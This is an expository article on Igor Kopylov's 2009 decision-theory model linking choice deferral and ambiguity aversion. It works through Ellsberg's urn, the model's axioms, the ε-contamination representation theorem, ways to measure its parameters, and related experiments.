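# Kopylov's model of choice deferral under incomplete preferences

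## Postponed choices, unknown odds and the model's two rankings

Choice deferral is the postponement of a decision until more information comes in. Ambiguity aversion is the tendency to prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. In *Choice deferral and ambiguity aversion* (2009), Igor Kopylov, an economist at the University of California, Irvine, combined the two in a mathematical model of a decision maker who has two rankings of the same uncertain prospects. One ranking shows what she picks when she has to pick now, and the other shows which choices she would make now even though she could wait. The second ranking may leave some pairs of prospects unranked, in which case decision theorists call the preferences incomplete. Decision theorists disagree about whether other people can exploit an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of trades (a "money pump"), and the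 dispute has more recently entered debates about advanced AI. Kopylov's paper does not discuss this dispute, but his model is precise enough to test the question on.

People often defer choices. A manager holds back a new product until the safety tests are in, and an investor waits to hear from an independent expert before moving money. On Kopylov's account, they wait because they do not yet know what they will later believe, and therefore which option they will prefer. Ambiguity aversion appears when people have little information and cannot wait, and the usual illustration is an urn.

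### Ellsberg's urn, with and without a wait

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are green or blue in a proportion the decision maker doesn't know. She may bet on the colour of one ball drawn at random, and she wins $100 if she is right.

In the first choice, between a bet on red and a bet on green, people typically choose red, which has a known chance of 1/3, while the chance of green could be anything from 0 to 2/3. In the second, between a bet on green-or-blue and a bet on red-or-blue, they typically choose green-or-blue, which has exactly 60 winning balls, while red-or-blue has between 30 and 90.

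Each choice looks sensible, but no single probability measure (probabilities for the colours that add up to 1) fits both, whatever she guesses about the 60 balls. If she bets on whatever she thinks is more likely, the first choice means p(red) > p(green), and the second means p(green) + p(blue) > p(red) + p(blue). Subtracting p(blue) from both sides of the second inequality gives p(green) > p(red), which contradicts the first.

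Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, devised the example. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), he argued that many reasonable people make such choices deliberately and do not wish to change them. In his view, they act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates imply, though they do not actually expect the worst.

Kopylov adds to the story that someone will announce the exact composition of the urn and that the decision maker may put off her choice until then.

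| Choice between | Winning balls | If she must choose now | If she can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and green | 30 against 0–60 | Red | Postpones |
| Green-or-blue and red-or-blue | 60 against 30–90 | Green-or-blue | Postpones |
| Green-or-blue and red | 60 against 30 | Green-or-blue | Green-or-blue, at once |

She postpones the first choice because she would want red if the announcement revealed 10 green balls, but green if it revealed 50. The second choice depends on the same unknown number. She has no reason to postpone the third, because green and blue together always make up 60 balls and no announcement could change her mind.

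A person can have reason to wait in the first two cases without disliking unknown odds. Someone who treats red and green as equally likely, and would willingly bet on either today, should still wait if she can, because the announcement will let her pick whichever colour has more balls. Deferral can therefore occur without ambiguity aversion, and a model of both needs some way to increase one without increasing the other.

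### Acts and mixtures

Kopylov uses Anscombe and Aumann's 1963 framework, which separates two kinds of uncertainty. A *state* of the world settles what the decision maker is unsure about. The urn has three states, one for each colour that might be drawn. A *lottery* is a list of prizes with known probabilities, such as a 50% chance of $100 on a fair coin flip. An *act* assigns a lottery to each state. The bet on red is an act that yields $100 for certain in the red state and $0 for certain in the other two. A *constant act* yields the same lottery in every state, so its odds are fully known.

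Acts can also be mixed. The mixture αf + (1−α)g, where α is a number from 0 to 1, yields in each state the lottery from f with probability α and the lottery from g with probability 1−α. For example, an equal mixture of the bet on green and the bet on red-or-blue gives a half chance of $100 in every state, because exactly one of the two bets wins whatever the ball's colour. Mixing these two acts with unknown odds produces an act with known odds. This is hedging, and it is central to much of the disagreement about how to choose under unknown odds.

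### The time line and the two preferences

The model has three stages. At the *ex ante* stage, the decision maker has only her current information. By the *interim* stage, she may have learned more, for example from experimental data, expert opinion or market odds, and she then makes any choices she postponed. At the *ex post* stage, the state is revealed, the randomizing device determines the outcome of the lottery, and she receives her prize. In the urn example, the announcement comes between the *ex ante* and *interim* stages, and the draw comes after the *interim* stage.

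Both rankings describe what she does at the ex ante stage:

- The **forced preference**, f ≿ g, holds when she chooses the act f rather than g and has no other option. Kopylov just calls this the preference; the word "forced" marks the contrast with the other ranking.
- The **firm preference**, f ≿* g, holds when she is willing to choose f rather than g now even though she could postpone the choice until the interim stage.

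Both are "at least as good as" rankings, so they allow ties. Near the end of the paper, Kopylov restates them in terms of menus. The firm preference f ≿* g holds when she considers committing to f today at least as good as keeping both f and g available until the interim stage. Kopylov reads this as a belief that she should still prefer f later, whatever she learns in the meantime. The data don't include what she does at the interim stage, so an observer can record both rankings today.

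Kopylov notes that people also postpone for reasons unrelated to their future beliefs, which weakens this reading. Some want to put off thinking about the matter, and others like to keep their freedom of choice. In either case, the observed firm preference would omit comparisons on which the person has a settled view. He proposes charging a small fee for postponing, perhaps 10 euro cents, adapted from an experimental design in Danan and Ziegelmeyer's *Are preferences complete?* (2006). Someone who can already work out that she will want f then has a reason to commit to it now. The fee has to stay small because it would also push her to commit when waiting is worth something to her but less than the fee.

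### Completeness, transitivity and independence

In expected utility, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, each prize has a number called its utility, and a lottery's score is the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The score of an act f under a probability measure q is Σ q(s)u(f(s)), where u(f(s)) is the utility of the lottery that f yields in state s and q(s) is the probability of that state. If $100 has utility 1 and $0 has utility 0, the expected utility of any bet on the urn is its probability of winning.

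A decision maker who ranks acts by expected utility under a single measure satisfies these conditions, among others:

- **Completeness:** for any two acts, she ranks at least one of them as high as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if she ranks f at least as high as g, and g at least as high as h, then she ranks f at least as high as h.
- **Independence:** she ranks f at least as high as g exactly when she ranks αf + (1−α)h at least as high as αg + (1−α)h, for any third act h and any α strictly between 0 and 1.

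The usual argument for independence uses a coin toss. If the agent gets f or g on heads, depending on her choice, and h on tails either way, then her choice matters only on heads, so she should choose as she would between f and g alone.

The typical choices on Ellsberg's urn violate this condition. The typical subject prefers a bet on red to a bet on green. By independence, she should keep that preference when each bet is mixed half-and-half with a bet on blue. The red-and-blue mixture gives a half chance of $100 if the ball is red or blue, so it is the same act as a coin toss between the red-or-blue bet and nothing. Likewise, the green-and-blue mixture is a coin toss between the green-or-blue bet and nothing. Independence also works in reverse, so removing the "nothing" half from both should leave her preferring red-or-blue to green-or-blue, but the typical subject chooses green-or-blue.

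To understand completeness, we need to distinguish being *indifferent* between two options, which means ranking each at least as high as the other, from having a *preferential gap*, which means ranking neither at least as high as the other. The two differ in how a person responds when one option improves slightly. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls the improved version a "sweetening", a prospect just like the original except that it is certainly better in some respect the agent cares about. If the bet on red pays one dollar more whatever ball is drawn, someone who was indifferent between red and green will now take red. Someone with a gap may still rank neither bet at least as high as the other. On the urn she has good reason to, because the announcement might still reveal 50 green balls, and an extra dollar would not make up for that. The two conditions are hard to tell apart from behaviour, so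 Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, built an experimental mechanism to distinguish them.

The firm preference of Kopylov's decision maker does not rank red against green. Her forced preference ranks every pair of options, and if she dislikes unknown odds, it ranks red strictly above green. The two are compatible because the firm preference describes her choices when she can postpone them, while the forced preference describes her choices when she must decide now.

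### Two earlier answers to unknown odds

If no single measure fits, an obvious alternative is to give the decision maker a set of measures. For the urn, the natural set contains every measure that gives red 1/3 and divides the remaining 2/3 between green and blue. Theorists in the 1980s used such sets in two ways.

The economist Truman Bewley proposed the **unanimity rule** in 1986. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2018) gives a slightly adapted version, in which the agent ranks one option at least as high as another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high under every measure in the set. The rule satisfies independence, since mixing two acts with the same third act adds the same amount to both sides under each measure and cannot reverse a unanimous ranking. It does not satisfy completeness. The bet on red has an expected utility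 of 1/3 under every measure, while that of the bet on green ranges from 0 to 2/3, so the rule does not rank them. It does rank the bet on green-or-blue, at 2/3, above the bet on red. If completeness is required as well, the set shrinks to one measure and the agent is again an ordinary expected-utility maximizer.

On the urn, the unanimity rule reproduces the "can wait" column exactly, but it doesn't specify what the agent does when she has to choose between two acts that it leaves unranked. Bewley added an assumption of inertia, under which she keeps the status quo unless some alternative is better under every measure. *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000) explains the motive, which is that without completeness an agent could make a series of mutually inconsistent decisions. Kopylov uses a second ranking instead, so his agent needs no status quo.

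The **maxmin rule** comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986). Their decision maker has too little information to settle on one probability measure, so she scores each act by its lowest expected utility over a set of measures. A bet on red then scores 1/3, green 0, green-or-blue 2/3 and red-or-blue 1/3, which yields the typical Ellsberg choices. Every act gets a number, so the ranking is complete, but it can violate independence. Gilboa and Schmeidler require independence only for mixtures with a constant act, arguing that the full condition does not account for hedging.

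*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the objection to full independence with an example. A decision maker knows nothing about the odds of two states. Act f pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and act g does the reverse, so by symmetry she ranks them equally. Mixing f half-and-half with itself gives f again, which is as uncertain as before, but mixing g half-and-half with f pays one half for certain. She can reasonably prefer the second mixture, although independence requires her to rank the two equally because she ranked f and g equally. Mixing f and g with a constant act cannot have this effect, because it smooths both acts to the same degree.

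Gilboa and colleagues also offer a reading of the two rankings that does not involve waiting. The incomplete ranking contains the choices that the decision maker can convince others are right, and the complete ranking contains those that others cannot convince her are wrong. They argue that independence suits the incomplete ranking because anyone who can prove that f is at least as good as g can add the standard argument for independence and prove the same of the corresponding mixtures, whereas an arbitrary choice comes with no proof to extend. Kopylov accepts this as a possible reading of the firm preference, but notes that choice behaviour alone would then no longer reveal the ranking, because an observer would also have to find out what the decision maker can justify. His mathematical results can apply on either reading.

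In that model, the incomplete ranking follows the unanimity rule and the complete one follows the maxmin rule, both using the same set of measures. Gilboa and colleagues concede that many critics find it unreasonable to judge an act wholly by its worst case. The maxmin rule also fits poorly with Ellsberg's description of people who lean towards the worst without expecting it. Kopylov keeps their unanimity rule for the firm preference but softens the maxmin rule for forced choices, giving only part of the weight to the worst case and the rest to a single measure that represents the decision maker's current beliefs.

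## The axioms and the formula they imply

Kopylov imposes seven conditions, or axioms, on the two rankings. He proves that a decision maker satisfies all seven if and only if her choices follow a particular pair of formulas, so anyone who objects to the formulas must object to at least one axiom. In the table, f, g and h are any acts and α is any number from 0 to 1.

| Axiom | Ranking | Condition |
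|---|---|---|
| 1. Completeness | Forced | f ≿ g or g ≿ f |
| 2. Consistency | Both | If f ≿* g, then f ≿ g |
| 3. Transitivity | Each separately | If f ranks at least as high as g, and g as h, then f ranks at least as high as h |
| 4. Continuity | Each separately | The values of α for which αf + (1−α)g ranks at least as high as h form a closed set, and so do those for which h ranks at least as high as the mixture |
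| 5. Monotonicity | Both | If f(s) ≿ g(s) in every state s, then f ≿* g |
| 6. Firm Independence | Firm | If f ≿* g, then αf + (1−α)h ≿* αg + (1−α)h |
| 7. Cautious Independence | Forced, with a proviso about the firm | If f ≿ g, then αf + (1−α)h ≿ αg + (1−α)h, provided that h hedges f at least as well as it hedges g |

Completeness covers only the forced preference, because someone who can wait may decline to commit to either act.

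Consistency connects the two rankings by requiring that if she takes f over g while she could still wait, she does not switch to g when she can no longer wait. The reverse does not hold, as the choice between red and green shows.

Transitivity rules out cycles in what the decision maker picks today and in what she expects to prefer later. Continuity, a technical condition, rules out sudden jumps in preference as the mixing weights change. Kopylov remarks that no finite number of observations could refute continuity.

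Monotonicity applies when f does at least as well as g in every state. For example, a bet on green-or-blue never does worse than a bet on green alone. No news about the urn could make her regret taking the better bet now, as long as her attitude to risk stays the same. Together with Consistency, this axiom makes the two rankings identical for constant acts, so she never postpones a choice between lotteries with known odds. She hesitates only because she does not know which probabilities she will hold later. The model therefore excludes hesitation from unsettled tastes, such as that of a person who cannot choose between two careers because she values them in different ways.

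Kopylov justifies Firm Independence by supposing that, by the interim stage, the decision maker will know enough to rank acts by expected utility, which satisfies independence. This is plausible for the urn, where every bet has known odds after the announcement, but less convincing for someone who expects to learn little before she has to choose.

### When mixing may reverse a forced choice

The new axiom is Cautious Independence. Full independence would rule out the typical choices on the urn, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's restricted version applies only to mixtures with constant acts. Kopylov's axiom covers more mixtures than theirs. To specify which ones, he needs a measure of how well one act hedges another, and he derives this measure from the firm preference.

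He calls f *more secure* than g if, whenever the decision maker firmly prefers g to a lottery, she also firmly prefers f to that lottery. (Both comparisons allow ties, so an act is as secure as itself.) The **security level** of an act, U*(f), is the utility of the best lottery that she would pass up for f at once, even if she could wait. If winning the $100 has utility 1 and winning nothing has utility 0, the bet on green-or-blue has a security level of 2/3, because she would take it over any lottery with at most a 2/3 chance of winning. The bet on green has a security level of 0, because the announcement might reveal that there are no green balls. In general, an act's security level is its lowest expected utility under the probability measures she thinks she may later hold.

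The **security premium** of a mixture is the amount by which its security level exceeds the average of the security levels of its parts:

SP(α, f, h) = U*(αf + (1−α)h) − [αU*(f) + (1−α)U*(h)]

It is never negative, because a mixture's worst case cannot be worse than the average of the worst cases of f and h. It is zero if h is constant, or if the same measure is worst for both f and h. It is positive if f does well where h does badly, so that h acts as a hedge.

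The exact axiom is that if f ≿ g and SP(α, f, h) ≥ SP(α, g, h), then αf + (1−α)h ≿ αg + (1−α)h. In place of the inequality between premiums, Kopylov requires a lottery l such that replacing l with h makes f's mixture more secure and g's mixture less secure (again allowing ties). He shows that this condition, which doesn't mention utility, is equivalent to the inequality.

The argument for the axiom is that the decision maker departs from expected utility only because of a bias towards secure acts. If mixing with h adds at least as much security to f as to g, that bias gives her no reason to abandon f. Kopylov bases the bias partly on a 1995 finding by the psychologists Craig Fox and Amos Tversky that people avoid unknown odds much more often when they compare them with something they know better. In his model, lotteries with known odds provide the comparison.

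The axiom implies several familiar conditions. If h is constant, both premiums are zero, and the axiom reduces to Gilboa and Schmeidler's restricted independence. If h is g, then g's premium is zero, and the axiom implies that αf + (1−α)g ≿ g whenever f ≿ g, so hedging between f and g is never worse than choosing g. Gilboa and Schmeidler assumed this separately and called it uncertainty aversion. If the firm preference is complete, every premium is zero, and the axiom becomes full independence. A person who never has a reason to wait must therefore maximize expected utility in her forced choices too.

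### The representation theorem

Kopylov's Theorem 1 concerns four components: a utility function u, a belief set Δ, a current belief p that belongs to Δ, and an ambiguity weight ε between 0 and 1. Δ is a set of probability measures that is convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and closed (it contains its boundary). The two rankings satisfy Axioms 1–7 if and only if some choice of these components makes both of the following true:

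- f ≿* g exactly when Σ q(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σ q(s)u(g(s)) for every q in Δ.
- f ≿ g exactly when U(f) ≥ U(g), where U(f) = (1−ε) Σ p(s)u(f(s)) + ε min Σ q(s)u(f(s)), and the minimum is over all q in Δ.

The condition for firm preference is Bewley's unanimity rule. The formula for forced choices averages the act's expected utility under her current belief with its security level, which has weight ε.

Ellsberg suggested a formula of this form in 1961 as an ad hoc explanation of the urn choices, describing p as an estimated distribution and 1−ε as the person's confidence in it. Kopylov supplied the axioms that imply the formula. Statisticians have used the same structure since the 1950s under the name "ε-contamination", but for them ε is the amount of error that p might contain. In Kopylov's model, Δ describes how imprecise the person's knowledge is, and ε describes how much that imprecision affects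 what she picks.

### The urn in numbers

Suppose that Δ contains every measure that gives red 1/3, that p gives each colour 1/3, and that ε is 1/2.

| Bet | Expected utility under p | Security level | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Green, or blue | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Red-or-green, or red-or-blue | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Green-or-blue | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

(The second and third rows each cover two separate bets with the same values.)

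With these values, she makes the typical Ellsberg choices, preferring red (1/3) to green (1/6) and green-or-blue (2/3) to red-or-blue (1/2). She currently believes red, green and blue are equally likely, so red's advantage over green comes entirely from its security level.

Independence also fails in this example. The bet on red has a higher utility than the bet on blue, 1/3 to 1/6, but the ranking reverses when each is mixed half-and-half with the bet on green. The mixture of red and green gives her a half chance of winning if the ball is red or green. Its expected utility is 1/3 under p and 1/6 in the worst case, so U is 1/4. The mixture of blue and green gives her a half chance of winning if the ball is green or blue, which is worth 1/3 under every measure in Δ, so U is 1/3.

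Cautious Independence permits this reversal because green hedges blue but not red. The security premium is 1/6 − (1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 0) = 0 for red and green, and 1/3 − 0 = 1/3 for blue and green. Red, the preferred act, has the smaller premium, so the axiom does not require it to remain preferred when both acts are mixed with green.

The formula for U gives a general rule for how mixing changes the gap between two acts:

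U(αf + (1−α)h) − U(αg + (1−α)h) = α[U(f) − U(g)] + ε[SP(α, f, h) − SP(α, g, h)]

Mixing multiplies the original gap by α and adds ε times the difference in security premiums. If f starts ahead and has at least as large a premium, neither term on the right can be negative, so f stays ahead, as Axiom 7 requires. For red and blue, the right-hand side is 1/2 × 1/6 + 1/2 × (0 − 1/3) = −1/12, which equals 1/4 − 1/3. With this p, the reversal occurs for any ε above 0.

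### What choices determine

Except in one case, the two rankings together determine Δ, p and ε uniquely. They determine u up to the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales.

The exception is what Kopylov calls extreme caution, in which she strictly prefers an act to a lottery in a forced choice only if she also firmly prefers it. This happens in two cases. If ε is 1, p has no weight in the formula, so any p in Δ fits her choices. If Δ contains only one measure, the worst case is the same as the current belief, so any ε fits.

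Uniqueness depends on observing both rankings. Forced choices alone reveal only a set Π of measures over which she behaves like a maxmin agent, and many combinations of p, ε and Δ produce the same Π. The simplest sets ε to 1 and Δ to Π. *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU* (Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq, 2021) also notes that the complete ranking alone does not identify the parameters of ε-contamination.

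Even together, the two rankings don't fully determine her future beliefs. One person might think that the urn could have any number of green balls from 0 to 60, while another is sure that the 60 balls are either all green or all blue. Because Δ is convex, it includes everything between these two extremes in both cases. If the two people have the same u, p and ε, the model assigns them the same choices.

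### Why the formula follows from the axioms

The proof uses earlier theorems to construct two sets of measures, then compares their shapes. A result of Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004) yields the first set, Δ, from the firm preference. Cautious Independence implies Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions, so their theorem yields the second set, Π, and forced choices maximize the lowest expected utility over Π.

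Kopylov compares the shapes of Δ and Π using two acts that each have a single worst measure in Δ and a single worst measure in Π. He shows that the line between the two acts' worst measures in Δ must be parallel to the line between their worst measures in Π. Otherwise, there would be acts f, g and h such that the decision maker is indifferent between f and g, and h hedges f better than it hedges g, yet she strictly prefers the mixture of g and h to the mixture of f and h. This would violate Cautious Independence.

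Three acts give a triangle of worst measures in each set. Triangles with parallel sides have the same shape, and because this holds for every such triple, Π as a whole must be a scaled copy of Δ:

Π = (1−ε){p} + εΔ

Each measure in Π lies a fraction ε of the way along the line from p to some measure in Δ. Consistency keeps Π inside Δ, so ε is at most 1 and p belongs to Δ. Taking the minimum over Π then gives the formula for U.

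In the urn example, Δ is a line segment running from 0 to 60 green balls. With ε at 1/2 and p in the middle, Π runs from 15 to 45, so in forced choices she acts as if the worst possibility for a bet on green were 15 green balls. Any shorter segment inside Δ is also a shrunken copy of it, so the restriction on shape has no effect here. With three colours in unknown proportions, Δ would be a triangle. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms would then allow Π to be a disc, whereas Kopylov's would require a smaller triangle with sides parallel to the original.

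### Special cases

If ε is 0, forced choices follow expected utility under p and show no ambiguity aversion. The decision maker may still postpone, because Δ can contain many measures. Raising ε increases ambiguity aversion without changing which choices she postpones, because the firm preference depends only on u and Δ.

Another special case is complete ignorance, in which Δ contains every probability measure on the states. She then commits to f over g only if f does at least as well in every state, and otherwise she waits. She might know nothing about the states, or she might expect to learn the true state before the interim stage. The worst case for an act is the worst lottery it could yield, so any bet on an event A that might not happen has value (1−ε)p(A).

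In that case she ranks such bets by p alone, and the Ellsberg pattern disappears. With the uniform p, the bets on red and green are both worth (1−ε)/3. The pattern on Ellsberg's urn therefore depends on her knowing that 30 balls are red, which excludes from Δ every measure that gives red a different probability. If ε is above 0, she still prefers a lottery with a known 1/3 chance of winning to either bet. Economists have used this version of the formula in models of asset pricing, insurance and search.

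If ε is 1, the model becomes that of Gilboa and colleagues. Their axiom of Caution, which is Kopylov's extreme caution, requires the decision maker to rank a lottery at least as high as any act that she does not firmly prefer to it. The maxmin rule comes mainly from this axiom. Gilboa and colleagues do not need to assume that hedging never hurts, because Caution already implies it. Cerreia-Vioglio (2016) proved in *Objective rationality and uncertainty averse preferences* that the maxmin rule still follows if independence for forced choices applies only to lotteries.

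### Is the worst case too extreme?

Caution has implausible consequences. Green is one of two colours that share 60 of the urn's 90 balls, but the urn might contain no green balls, so the decision maker does not firmly prefer the bet on green to a lottery with a 1% chance of $100. Under Caution, she then cannot strictly prefer the bet even when she cannot wait, and under the maxmin rule she takes the lottery, which is a very timid choice. Gilboa and colleagues themselves describe Caution as much more demanding than Consistency, and they list Kopylov's model among the alternatives.

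An ε below 1 avoids this result. With ε at 1/2 and the uniform p, green is worth 1/6, so she prefers it to any lottery with less than a 1/6 chance of winning. Her forced choices can also respond to evidence that does not rule out any composition of the urn. Suppose ε is 1/4 and a hint raises her p for green to 1/2 but leaves Δ unchanged. Green is then worth 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, and she picks it over red. If ε were 1, the hint would not affect her choice.

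Cerreia-Vioglio weakens Caution differently, requiring only that for each lottery x there is some lottery y, possibly better than x, that she ranks at least as high as every act she does not firmly prefer to x. He proves that when utility is unbounded, combining this axiom with Gilboa and Schmeidler's restricted independence restores full Caution. Kopylov keeps restricted independence but does not impose Cerreia-Vioglio's axiom. If ε is below 1 and p assigns green positive probability, then as the prize for a bet on green grows, the bet's value in a forced choice grows without limit while its security level stays at 0.

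Lowering ε makes her less averse to unknown odds, but never makes her prefer them. People sometimes do prefer them, and *Unanimity of two selves in decision making* (2024) describes the experimental evidence as showing neither complete aversion to ambiguity nor complete preference for it. Frick and colleagues allow for both aversion and preference by dividing all the weight between the worst case and the best case, with none on p. In the urn example, a weight of 3/4 on the worst case again makes green worth 1/6, while any weight below 1/2 makes green worth more than red. Kopylov proposed a formula with separate weights for p, the worst case and the best case, but left the axioms for its general form as an open problem.

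## Measuring the parameters and testing the model

In standard theory, an observer can infer a person's probabilities from her bets. If she would rather bet on red than on green, she must think red more likely. But Kopylov's decision maker may choose red only because it is more secure, so an observer has to separate her beliefs from her caution.

### Separating belief from caution

Kopylov's Theorem 2 shows when the current belief p determines a forced choice. If f is at least as secure as g and has at least as high an expected utility under p, the decision maker ranks f at least as high as g. Unless she is extremely cautious, p is the only probability measure for which this always holds. If one act has the higher expected utility under p but the other is more secure, the choice also depends on ε.

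Bets on green and blue both have a security level of 0, so she prefers the bet on whichever colour is more likely under p. An observer can measure how much more likely it is by lowering the prize on that colour until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent between $100 on green and a prize on blue with half the utility of $100, she considers blue twice as likely as green. Since red has probability 1/3, p must be 2/9 for green and 4/9 for blue.

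Theorem 3 does the same for ε. It compares two people with the same firm preference. Suppose the second person ranks a more secure act at least as high as a less secure one whenever the first does. Kopylov proves that this happens exactly when the formulas fit both people with the same u, Δ and p, and the second person's ε is at least as high as the first's. A higher ε therefore means only a stronger pull towards secure acts.

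### Four numbers for one event

For practical measurement, Kopylov proposes comparing bets with lotteries. The observer takes an event A and its complement Aᶜ (the event that A does not happen). For each, he finds the highest chance of winning $100 in a lottery that she would still give up for a $100 bet on the event. He does this once when she must choose immediately, which gives the forced value π, and once when she may postpone, which gives the firm value π*. With Δ, p and ε as in the earlier urn example, the bet on blue and its complement have these values:

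| Bet | Forced value | Firm value |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1/6 | 0 |
| Red-or-green | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Sum | 2/3 | 1/3 |

If she had a single probability measure and no ambiguity aversion, both sums would be 1. The forced values fall short of 1 by 1/3, and the firm values by 2/3. In the model, the forced shortfall is always ε times the firm shortfall, because p(A) and p(Aᶜ) add up to 1 and only the worst-case part of the formula can lose anything. Therefore:

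ε = [1 − π(A) − π(Aᶜ)] / [1 − π*(A) − π*(Aᶜ)] = (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2

p(blue) = [π(blue) − επ*(blue)] / (1 − ε) = (1/6 − 0) / (1/2) = 1/3

The procedure needs an event with unknown odds. For the bet on red, both shortfalls are zero and the ratio is undefined. If the two shortfalls are equal and positive, ε is 1 and her choices contain no information about p. If only the forced shortfall is zero, ε is 0. (Kopylov writes that any ε fits when forced values always add up to 1, but by his own uniqueness result this is true only if the firm values do so as well.)

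The firm values also give the limits of Δ. The lowest probability of blue is its firm value, 0, and the highest is 2/3, which is 1 minus the firm value of red-or-green. On this urn, these limits and the known share of red determine Δ. If the proportions of all three colours were unknown, the limits would not be enough to determine Δ, because a disc and a hexagon drawn around it can have the same limits for every event. The observer would then also need the security levels of acts with more than two prizes.

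Small errors in the four numbers can matter a great deal. Kopylov's Appendix B supposes that each measured value is wrong by at most e. The estimate of ε is then wrong by at most

4e / [1 − π*(A) − π*(Aᶜ) − 2e],

and the estimate of p(A) by at most 4e/(1 − ε), where the π* and ε are the measured ones. If e is 0.01, the bound for ε in the blue example is about 0.06, and the bound for p(blue) is 0.08. (Kopylov states the first bound for every ε compatible with the measurements. That is too strong, because a step in his derivation drops a term, and the compatible values here span about 0.09. The bound does hold for the estimate that the ratio gives.)

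The method fails when Δ is small or ε is close to 1. If Δ is small, the denominator in the first bound is close to zero. For example, if she knew that the urn held between 28 and 32 blue balls, the bound for ε would be about 1.6, which is uninformative because ε is between 0 and 1. If ε is close to 1, p has almost no influence on her choices. An estimated ε of 0.9, for example, leaves an error of up to 0.4 in p.

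### Experiments on the weight of the worst case

Selwyn Becker and Fred Brownson ran the earliest relevant experiment in 1964. Kopylov cites it as some evidence that people put a constant weight on the worst case and reports an average weight of 0.768. Camerer and Weber (1992) describe the design in *Recent Developments in Modeling Preferences*. Subjects saw ten pairs of urns that differed in how precisely they knew the number of red balls, and played one of their choices for $1. To draw from an urn with exactly 50 red balls, they gave up an average of 72% of the bet's expected value when the other urn had between 0 and 100 red balls, and 28% when it had between 40 and 60.

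The weight of 0.768 is too high for people in general, because Becker and Brownson screened their subjects and kept only the roughly half who showed ambiguity aversion. A constant weight also fits the two payments badly. Assume that p is one half and that utility is proportional to money, which is reasonable for $1. The worst case of the 0–100 urn is a loss of the whole expected value, so paying 72% implies an ε of 0.72. The worst case of the 40–60 urn is only 20% below the expected value, so even someone with an ε of 1 should pay no more than 20%, but subjects paid 28%. Perhaps they didn't quite believe the stated range, but Becker and Brownson could not check this, because nobody had the option to postpone and Δ had to come from the instructions.

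### Experiments on postponing

Danan and Ziegelmeyer did let people postpone their choice, and Kopylov adapted their small fee for postponing. Danan (2005) explains in *Dissertation Abstract* that subjects attended two sessions and chose between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely gains. They could commit in the first session and earn a small bonus, or keep both options open until the second. Subjects postponed often enough that measured indecisiveness differed significantly from zero, and it was about the same for safer and riskier lotteries.

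This is a problem for Kopylov's model, which rules out postponing the choice when both options have known odds. If the subjects were really undecided, they were unsure how much risk they wanted to take.

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) studied doubts about tastes directly. In two experiments at the University of St Andrews, they offered people menus drawn from five headsets of similar price but different features. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could postpone choosing for a fee of £1 in the first experiment and 50 pence in the second. Subjects paid the fee only if the menu counted and they won a headset. About a third of the second group postponed at least once, and these subjects postponed on nearly half of the menus.

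Costa-Gomes and colleagues then checked whether people contradicted themselves, for example by taking headset x when y was available and later taking y when x was available. In the pooled data, 71% of those who could postpone never contradicted themselves, compared with 57% of those who could not. Part of the gap arises because people who postpone make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Correcting for this shrinks the gap from 14 percentage points to 4. A further experiment with money lotteries found no significant overall difference between the groups.

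Among subjects who scored high on a questionnaire about indecisiveness, 47% were fully consistent when they had to choose and 78% when they could postpone. Among decisive subjects, the figures were 70% and 72%. In Kopylov's model, forced preferences are transitive however much the decision maker hesitates, but those of many indecisive people evidently are not. Their inconsistencies were mostly small, however. On average, removing less than one choice per subject would have made the forced group fully consistent.

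### Separating incompleteness from other causes

Halevy and colleagues object that people may postpone for reasons other than incomplete preferences, for instance because their tastes change between sessions or because they use the time to learn. In two later designs, participants therefore make all their choices at once and can randomize instead of delaying.

In Cettolin and Riedl's *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), subjects chose between a lottery and a bet with unknown odds, or let a random device choose for them. In Kopylov's formula, the value of a mixture of an act and a lottery is the average of their values. Randomizing is therefore worse than choosing the better option unless the subject is indifferent, which can happen at most once in a list of steadily improving lotteries. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that half of the subjects randomized more than once. In a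 follow-up, half of these repeat randomizers would never pay a small amount to randomize, which suggests they could not rank the options. About a third always paid, which suggests they liked randomizing for its own sake.

Halevy and colleagues asked 218 subjects to bet on which of two shapes was larger. Subjects stated the winning chance that would make a lottery as good as a bet on the left shape, did the same for the right shape, and then chose between the bets or mixed them. They could state a range instead of a single chance, and a coin toss then decided between the bet and any lottery inside the range. The first two questions come close to measuring Kopylov's forced values for an event and its complement. His formula, like any version of the maxmin rule, predicts that subjects will state single numbers that add up to at most 1.

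Subjects gave at least one range in 41% of rounds, which contradicts the formula. In another 53% of rounds, their answers fitted ordinary expected utility. Less than 3% of rounds had two single-number answers that fitted common models with sets of probability measures, including the maxmin rule, but not expected utility. The ambiguity weight would therefore have explained very little in this experiment.

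To find out why people mixed the two bets, Halevy and colleagues worked out what any complete ranking that favours hedging would permit, using only weak assumptions. Indifference could explain 32% of the rounds in which people mixed, and hedging could explain another 38%. Neither could explain the remaining 30%, which they take as a sign of incomplete preferences.

The ranges look much like Kopylov's firm preference. Under the unanimity rule, someone who gives the left shape a range of 40% to 70% should give the right shape 30% to 60%, so the four limits should average 50%. In about half of the rounds with a range, the average was between 49% and 51%. One explanation is that subjects used the coin toss to avoid committing themselves, as other people use postponement. If so, the experiment measured something close to firm preferences and did not show what subjects would have done if forced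 to choose.

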